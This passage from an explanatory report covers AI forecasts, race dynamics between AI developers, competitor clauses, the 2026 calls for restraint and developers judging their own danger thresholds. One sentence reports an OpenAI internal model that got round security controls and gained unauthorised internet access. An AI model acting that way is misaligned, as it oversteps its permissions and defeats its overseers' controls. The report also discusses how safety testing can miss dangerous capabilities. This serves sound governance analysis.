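*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which developers race and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and said they were aiming for accuracy, not making a recommendation. The November 2026 update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Unlike the original, it also recommends a substantial deliberate slowdown, but its 2027 date for AI that can replace human researchers assumes there won't be one.

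There is no contradiction in this. A doctor can say that a patient will probably have a heart attack without treatment, and then prescribe the treatment. But readers need to keep the conditional forecast separate from the overall probability. Suppose a capability has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10 per cent chance if developers do, and that a slowdown has a probability of 25 per cent. Then

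chance of arrival by the end of 2027 = 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%

If the forecast alarms enough people to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50 per cent, the overall figure falls to 40 per cent, but the conditional forecast is still 70 per cent. Stating the condition therefore keeps the forecast from changing when people react as the forecasters hope, and lets a planner estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

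The protection is incomplete, because the same forecast could attract investment while nobody slows down, and the 70 per cent figure would then be too low. Stating a condition also makes the forecast harder to check. If developers slow down and the capability doesn't arrive, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Forecasters and their critics could disagree over whether a slowdown was substantial. A strict cap on research compute might explain why a forecast was wrong by a year, but a 14-day waiting period hardly could.

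### Acting before a rule takes effect

An announced rule is a forecast of what a government will do, and people who expect to lose from the rule may act before it takes effect. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described one example, the green paradox. Owners of oil and coal who expect carbon taxes to rise have a reason to sell more beforehand, so promising strict climate policy later could increase emissions now. For example, an owner who can make a $30 profit on a barrel today, or a profit worth $32 in today's money by selling it later, will wait. An announced future tax worth $5 in today's money cuts the later profit to $27, so the owner sells now.

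This argument is theoretical, but researchers have measured the same kind of behaviour in North Carolina's forests. The US Endangered Species Act restricts felling where a protected species lives, but lets owners fell trees that the species might move into later. One such species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, nests in old pines. Under guidelines from 1985, an owner whose land held one colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres, and the estimated loss of timber income was $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. Owners near existing colonies therefore had a reason to cut their pines before the birds arrived.

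Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, estimated how nearby woodpecker colonies affected the chance that a forest plot was felled. They used 1,199 plots surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990, and counted the colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each. They controlled for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and whether a timber company owned it.

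A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being felled during those six years if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171, the average for the counties where the birds were most common. Owners in those counties also felled trees about three years younger than those felled where the birds were scarce. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes while most made none. They estimate that early felling removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of suitable forest, which could have supported 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

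The effect is modest, and the evidence has limits. The count within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect, which Lueck and Michael suggest may be because some of the closest plots were already under restrictions that stopped their owners from felling. The plots with the most birds nearby were also concentrated in one part of the state, so another regional difference could explain part of the result. The study also doesn't show that the law harmed the woodpecker overall, because it couldn't measure how much habitat the law saved on land where the birds already lived.

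Sudden announcements seem to have produced stronger reactions. Reason's *Rare Woodpecker Sends Town Running for Chain Saws* quotes a news report from Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina. One February, the federal wildlife agency published a map of 15 active woodpecker sites there and said it was working on another that could place whole neighbourhoods under restrictions. Landowners cut down thousands of trees over the next six months. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* reports that the town issued 368 timber-cutting permits after that February, largely because owners feared regulation. Lueck and Michael mention a similar rush in 1999, when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. In a few months, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they usually did in a year.

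The design of a rule can reduce this behaviour. In 1992 the wildlife agency drafted new guidance that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect. In 1995 it began to offer owners who protected the birds already on their land an exemption from further restrictions if more came. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s, which fits these changes but doesn't prove they were the cause. In national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the trees, the same law reduced felling.

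### Deadlines and thresholds for AI models

AI developers have similar incentives. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the Act may not cover models that were on the market before that date, and that such rules could make releasing a covered model less attractive. A developer could therefore gain by releasing a model before the rules take effect or by keeping its training just below the threshold.

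The evidence is limited. Kumar and Manning describe these incentives but report no developer acting on them. Such behaviour would also be hard to recognise, because a company that released a model in July 2025 might have been avoiding the August deadline or might simply have finished its work.

An unusual cluster of models just below the threshold, or a shortage of models above it, would be more convincing evidence of avoidance. Kumar and Manning's forecast is a possible baseline for judging a shortage. They used trends from 2017 to 2023 to forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A much smaller number might mean that developers were avoiding the rule, or that they were using more of their compute for experiments or to serve customers.

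A developer can stay below the threshold without delaying a dangerous capability. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and algorithms that are twice as efficient has the same effective compute as one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the old algorithms, but the rule would cover only the second. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Developers would find a moving threshold harder to plan around because it depends partly on what their rivals train.

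The longer the notice and the more developers can speed up, the further a rush could bring a capability forward. Suppose a government announces a cap on research compute a year before it starts, and the cap would delay a capability by 12 months. If developers work 20 per cent faster during that year, they gain 2.4 months, and the cap still delays arrival by 9.6 months. They would have to double their pace to cancel the delay. Six months' notice would halve the gain from a rush but give companies less time to prepare for the rule.

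Developers may gain less from rushing than landowners do. A landowner who has sold the timber keeps the money, while a company earns money from a model only as long as it is allowed to operate it. A rule that also covers existing models would therefore remove much of the reason to release them early. It would do less to discourage early research, since a company can keep using any better algorithms it finds before the deadline. If developers expect the rule to make new models permanently less profitable, they may even invest less as soon as the government announces it.

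Developers can also delay a capability trigger by keeping a model private, because the trigger, unlike a calendar deadline, depends on what outsiders can measure. In the earlier example, a trigger at an 8-hour time horizon gave 10.8 months of warning before the hazard at 64 hours. If announcing that trigger led a developer to keep the first 8-hour model private for three months, the government would have only 7.8 months of warning, even though the hazardous capability would arrive no earlier.

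## What do rival developers do when one of them stops at a trigger?

If an AI developer reaches a trigger and stops, its rivals can carry on as before, speed up or stop as well. Depending on which they choose, the pause could delay a dangerous capability by many months or only change who gets it first. Economists have studied a similar question since the 1970s in models of patent races, where several firms pursue one invention and the first to succeed takes most of the profit.

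### How much faster rivals must go to cancel a stop

Glenn Loury published an influential model of such a race in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reworked it in 1980. A firm's research spending buys it a certain chance of success each year. Nobody knows when success will come, but spending more makes it likely to come sooner. If each of *n* developers succeeds at a constant rate of λ per year, the expected time until the first success is

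expected wait = 1 / (*n* × λ)

Suppose three developers are trying to automate AI research, and each would succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year. Their combined rate is 0.6, so the expected wait until one succeeds is 20 months. If one of them stops, the expected wait rises to 30 months. But if the other two work hard enough to raise their rates to 0.3 each, it falls back to 20. The pause then causes no expected delay, and the developer that stopped has given up its one in three chance of being first.

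The increase *x* that exactly cancels a stop comes from setting the old and new combined rates equal:

(*n* − 1) × λ × (1 + *x*) = *n* × λ, so *x* = 1 / (*n* − 1)

If one of two equal developers stops, the other must double its rate of progress to keep the combined rate unchanged. With five equal developers, the remaining four need to raise theirs by only 25 per cent each, so a stop is easier to offset when there are more developers. Developers are rarely equal, though. If the one that stops contributes a share *s* of the combined rate, the others need to raise theirs by *s*/(1 − *s*). That is 100 per cent if the developer that stops was responsible for half the field's progress, and 11 per cent if it was responsible for a tenth.

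A temporary stop achieves much less. If one of the three developers stops for six months and nobody reacts, the expected wait rises by less than two months.

The constant rate is the least realistic part of this model. It gives a developer that has worked for five years the same chance of reaching the capability as one that started yesterday, so nobody can be ahead. In practice, AI developers build on their earlier work and know roughly who is leading. If the leader stops and the runner-up continues at its old pace, the capability is delayed only by the length of the lead.

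### Whether rivals would speed up at all

When one firm leaves, the others spend more on research in Loury's version of the model and less in Lee and Wilde's. In Loury's version, firms commit their whole research budget at the start. An extra rival makes it more likely that the money will be wasted, so each firm spends less. In Lee and Wilde's version, firms pay as they go and stop once anyone succeeds. An extra rival makes it more urgent to finish first, so each firm spends more.

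How strongly rivals react depends on how quickly research costs rise as the success rate increases. The figures below are for costs that rise with the square of the success rate, and they leave out interest.

| What the two remaining developers do | Rate of each | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.20 | 30 months |
| React as firms do in Loury's version | 0.21 | 28 months |
| React as firms do in Lee and Wilde's version | 0.17 | 36 months |
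| Cancel the stop completely | 0.30 | 20 months |

The remaining developers' response doesn't come close to offsetting the stop in either version. To offset it, they would have to value winning about twice as much as before in Loury's version, or 1.8 times as much in Lee and Wilde's. This could happen if they took the stop as a sign that a very valuable capability was near. They might also gain investors or staff from the developer that stopped. AI companies fit neither version neatly, because they commit to data centres years ahead but can move chips and researchers between projects within weeks. The wider economic literature is also mixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites work in which competition encourages innovation under some conditions and discourages it under others.

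### Races in which developers can skip precautions

A rival can also gain ground by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

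At the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety, the winner's precautions depend on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = μ / (*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

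Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. With three teams, the chance of disaster works out as follows.

| Conditions | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Weaker enmity, risk-taking matters more (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 67% | 81% | 75% |

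Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that can't tell whether it is narrowly ahead has no reason to cut its precautions in the cases where doing so would decide the race. Knowing everyone's progress is the most dangerous situation in the first row, but not in the second. In the second row, weak teams that know only their own capability take large risks even when their rivals are just as weak. If they knew their rivals' capability too, some of them would not need to take those risks.

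Fewer teams usually means less danger. With the settings in the first row, going from three teams to two cuts the three risks to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. These figures are averages over races in which any team might be missing. A capability trigger normally stops the leader first, so the same reductions may not apply when a team drops out at a trigger.

Suppose the three teams have public capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, with *e* at 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety level is 0.3. If the leader stops, the second team takes the lead with a margin of 0.1 and cuts its safety level to 0.1. If the second team stops instead, the leader's margin and safety level both rise to 0.4. In this model, the leader is the developer most likely to reach a trigger, and its departure also lowers the others' safety the most.

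The model has no dates, so it can't show how much delay is gained in exchange for the extra risk. Its teams also differ only in skill. If the developer willing to stop is also unusually careful, its leaving the race adds more risk than these figures suggest.

### What a public trigger tells rivals

A developer that announces it has reached a trigger reveals how far it has got. Under the formula Δ / *e*, the effect on safety depends on what the leader and its rivals learn about the gap between them. A leader that learns it is well ahead can take its time, while one that learns its lead is narrow has a reason to hurry. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found both effects in a later model of technology races (2024), and also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory. A public trigger is therefore safest when the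 announcement shows that nobody else is close.

A developer that stops at a trigger could tell a regulator or an outside evaluator instead of the public. This would avoid revealing to rivals that the race is close, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Rival governments also worry about their security. In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled races between states for risky technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work of this kind as combining the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race with the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others feel less safe. On this view, a credible stop should calm rivals because it removes part of the threat they were reacting to. If they don't believe the stop,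 it wouldn't calm them, and they might hurry in case the other side is working in secret.

A trigger also has to fire before anyone can react to it, and competition can prevent that. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat a set of safety tests as giving a minimum estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the model's true level is *y*, the trigger is at *y*\* and the tests have a constant sensitivity *k* in between, the chance of missing the crossing is

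exp( −*k* × (*y* − *y*\*) )

If a model is half a unit past the trigger, tests with a sensitivity of 2 miss it 37 per cent of the time. If a developer in a hurry halves its testing, the miss rate rises to 61 per cent. Bova and colleagues warn that competition between developers can leave testing with too few resources, or stop people from acting on sound test results.

### How people behave in simulated races

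Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of these ideas on 338 participants, who played an AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

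In an exploratory analysis, players reacted to each other's choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had just made one, and a safe opponent made a player more likely to switch to safe development. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

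That last result is encouraging for a developer that hopes others will follow its example, but it comes from patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions had failed. The experiment also didn't test how opponents respond when a player stops, because even a "safe" player kept advancing. And the setbacks fell on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everybody.

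Games with more realistic roles have given less encouraging results. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and technology companies that compete to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the three people who led 43 games between 2020 and 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, but deception was common. One player, acting for Microsoft, signed a treaty that banned advancing capabilities before the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Cooperation usually came from governments, through nationalisation or partnerships with companies.

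The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing is weak evidence that real companies would do the same. The secret breaches are more informative, because the rules allowed secrecy but didn't require it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognizing the problem early, spending years building trust, and making agreements with rigorous verification. Agreements that players drafted in a hurry near the end of a game often failed.

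### How developers have reacted to rivals' advances

Real developers have repeatedly sped up after a competitor's success. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks and announced its own chatbot the following February. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. Anthropic was working to keep up with competitors' launches while preparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same period.

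These cases show that companies watch each other closely, but they are weaker evidence about when a capability arrives. Releasing a finished model a month early changes when customers get it but may not change the research schedule. The companies were also reacting to an advance, whereas a rival that has just seen a competitor stop has less reason to fear being left behind.

Some developers have written their likely reaction into their safety rules. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's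 Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Companies revise these documents often, so planners need to check the current text.

A competitor clause is a written response function that makes a developer's trigger conditional on what its rivals do. It protects a careful company from losing its place to a reckless one for no benefit. But if every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the worst, one careless release can loosen the rules of all the others.

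Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that once another developer had created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. The argument is less convincing for loss of control, because each system is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If two systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total chance from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

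### The calls for restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that automation. They said that competition strongly discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they did not offer to do so themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone.

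The chief executives went further in September. On the morning of the 12th, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that proposed improving capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed by early afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

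They gave up little by agreeing, and others soon asked for proof. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader benefits from a joint slowdown because it keeps its lead, so proposing one doesn't by itself show that it would accept a loss.

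Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, links that delay to an internal model that had got round security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. The delay is therefore better evidence that companies stop after a security incident of their own than that they stop because a rival has.

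The closest thing to a test came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting period described earlier. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no matching delay. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). By early December rivals had had less than a week to respond, so the lack of a matching delay was still weak evidence of what they would do.

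Investors' reactions were mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted that AI shares fell after the September endorsements, and said the market gives developers a strong incentive not to slow down. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many things affect a share price on a single day, but the rise suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders.

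Amodei also describes a way for restraint to spread without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices led them to choose it, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Recruits can plausibly spread a testing method this way, but a rival would have to give up much more to copy a long pause.

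### What makes a rival match a stop

The Council on Foreign Relations describes the companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, each side would do better to carry on even if it knew the other had stopped, and whether that is true of AI depends on the stakes.

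The scores from *Racing to the Precipice* help to show why. Suppose one developer has stopped, and its rival can press on and be sure of finishing first, with a 70 per cent chance that its AI is safe. If the rival waits too, the extra time raises the chance of safety to 90 per cent, but each developer is then equally likely to finish first. Pressing on is worth 0.7 to the rival, and waiting is worth

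0.9 × (1 − *e*/2)

When enmity is weak (*e* = 0.2), waiting is worth 0.81 to the rival, and it should stop too. When *e* is 1, waiting is worth only 0.45, and it should race. Waiting and racing are equally good when *e* is about 0.44. High stakes can therefore favour either choice. The rival has more reason to wait if the danger to everyone is greater and the extra time would reduce it, and more reason to race if it has a greater fear of the other side winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) emphasises the second effect, and argues that when every party places enormous value on being first, there is less time for safety work, more secrecy and less chance of cooperation between the United States and China.

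Verifying that a developer has stopped matters most when its rival's choice between waiting and racing is close. If the developer is secretly continuing, a rival that waits will lose the race to an AI with a 70 per cent chance of being safe, while a rival that races has an even chance of winning. At *e* = 0.2, the rival should wait unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 61 per cent. At *e* = 0.4, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent.

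Outside evaluators can reduce that doubt, and Amodei calls them the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. They could also give rivals the evidence they need that a company has stopped training, without publishing how capable its models are. Rivals who knew exactly how close the race is could become less careful.

The size of the lead decides how long a developer can wait for rivals to join it. If a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *v* of its old speed while its rival keeps going at the old speed, the rival catches up after

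*L* / (1 − *v*) months

By Amodei's estimate, a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A leader that is three months ahead loses its lead in three months if it stops completely, in six if it continues at half speed, and in fifteen if it continues at 80 per cent of its old speed. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, a leader at half speed would stay ahead for one to two years.

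Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American position is stronger than these gaps suggest, because the United States has about nine times China's AI compute and could use it to speed up again. That advantage would be smaller if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not pool theirs. It is also a national advantage, so it gives little reassurance to an American company deciding whether to stop before its domestic rivals do.

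Whether the leader stops or only slows down, it has given up exactly *L* months of progress by the time the rival catches up. Slowing down causes no more delay than stopping, but it gives evaluators longer to check what rivals are doing and rivals longer to decide whether to slow down too.

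## What changes when the planner is also the developer?

A leading developer that decides how long to wait for its rivals also helps decide when a dangerous capability will arrive, because it buys the chips, hires the researchers and chooses when the next training run begins. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. Outsiders can take those commitments as given when they forecast Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic's own planners chose them.

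### Forecasts that are partly plans

A developer's forecast of when it will reach its next capability depends on how hard the work is and on the developer's own plans, including how many people it assigns and when it starts. Suppose a company expects to reach a capability nine months after it starts a training run. If it plans to start in November, the forecast is August. If it delays the start until January, the forecast moves to October, even though the company has learned nothing new about the technology.

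Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to make forecasts of this kind. The code is voluntary, dates from July 2025, and gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories sort their models into tiers of risk, then estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions.

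It makes sense to ask the developer when a capability will arrive, because it is best placed to know, but it is hard to hold the developer to its answer. A company that expects more scrutiny as it nears the next tier has a reason to name a late date, and if the capability arrives early, it can say that its plans changed. A company that is raising money has a reason to name an early date. The developer's stated assumptions are most useful if they include planned compute and the start dates of training runs, because a regulator can then tell whether slow technical progress or the company's own schedule explains a late date.

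### Early knowledge and direct control

Developers can forecast their own models' capabilities well once work on those models is under way. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence of such capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the forecast. The company now believed that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

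A government with no access to the company would have had to wait for the release to test the model. OpenAI had more than three weeks' notice before it was sure, and it paused some work and slowed Astra down in the meantime. But OpenAI could already test the model it was forecasting. A forecast about a model that nobody has begun to train depends much more on what the company intends to do.

Astra's developer was able to slow it without legislation or anyone else's consent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Building the safeguards needed to restart safely can take far longer, and the system has no effect on anyone else's models.

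In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. That is a good description of a hazard that depends on the planner's choices. It also means that some of the people best able to reduce the danger earn their living from the work that creates it.

### The incentive to judge a threshold uncrossed

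A conflict of interest can affect a decision even if everyone involved is honest about the evidence. Suppose a developer isn't sure whether its new model has passed a danger threshold. Let *p* be the chance that it has, *K* the cost of acting as though it has, and *H* the harm that acting would prevent if the threshold really has been passed. If the developer bears only a share *a* of that harm, acting pays for the developer when

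*p* × *a* × *H* > *K*

and for society as a whole when

*p* × *H* > *K*

In an invented example, acting would cost a developer $1 billion and prevent a harm of $10 billion, a fifth of which would fall on the developer. Society would want the developer to act if the chance of harm were above 10 per cent, but a developer that weighed only its own losses would wait until it was above 50 per cent. Both could agree that the chance is 30 per cent and still disagree about whether that is high enough to act.

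Developers sometimes have an incentive to present their research as speeding up, such as when they are selling shares on a plan to have AI build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing for its share sale as a plan to do this, or "close the loop", along with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A planner who relies on a developer's statements therefore needs to know whether the developer wrote them for regulators or for investors.

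### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's own trigger for AI research automation shows how much room there is for judgement. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework, and the current version took effect on 8 July 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, dramatically accelerated progress, has three parts:

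- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate.
- AI's automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose a capability score normally rose by 10 points a year, and by 13 in the best stretch before AI contributed much. A rise of 20 points a year would be double the first baseline, but doubling the second would take 26.

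In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

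In its review of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

According to Zinner, most relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so more careful arithmetic could not have settled the matter. The answer depended on the burden of proof. A trigger would have fired in July if it required only that a crossing be plausible, but not if it required a crossing to be more likely than not.

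Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, in successive versions of its securities filing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Cotra compared that estimate with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

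Cotra's reading is well supported on the cause, because the policy requires only that AI's contribution be plausible, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The baseline is easier to challenge. METR compared the past year with the average pace over the preceding 19 months, which may have been slower than Anthropic's fastest period without much AI help. METR's figures also imply that Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so its actual pace is only about 1.7 times what it could expect without AI today.

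On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Cotra had reached the same verdict as Anthropic's investor statement, but based it on progress already made.

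Judging by expectation is right for a plan with a lead time, because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them. A company that waited for the scores to confirm a faster trend would lose part of its warning. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's determination came almost four months later, which is longer than METR's latest doubling time for time horizons. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. In its filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

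Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American law makes a company liable to investors for materially misleading statements in a prospectus, which may be why the news appeared there first. But that liability also leads companies to list every risk they can think of, so a statement in a prospectus could be more candid than a safety report or more cautious than the evidence requires.

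### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The August risk report also covered a model that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A government that monitored only public models would have been misled about how far AI research automation had gone, and even the report described the situation as it stood a month before publication.

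Some of this secrecy may make people safer. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might have held the model back because it was too dangerous to release or because releasing it would help others go faster. Anthropic gave the second reason for redacting parts of METR's November assessment. A firm that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would redact much the same material, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the redactions.

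The terms of access determine how much an outside evaluator can correct. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the later assessment of AI acceleration, METR saw much more information but published much less of it. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

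An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has its own reason to be lenient, but METR (2026) does not seem to have been lenient in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same risk and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and said the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Six months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of acceleration short of full automation.

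### Promises made before they cost much

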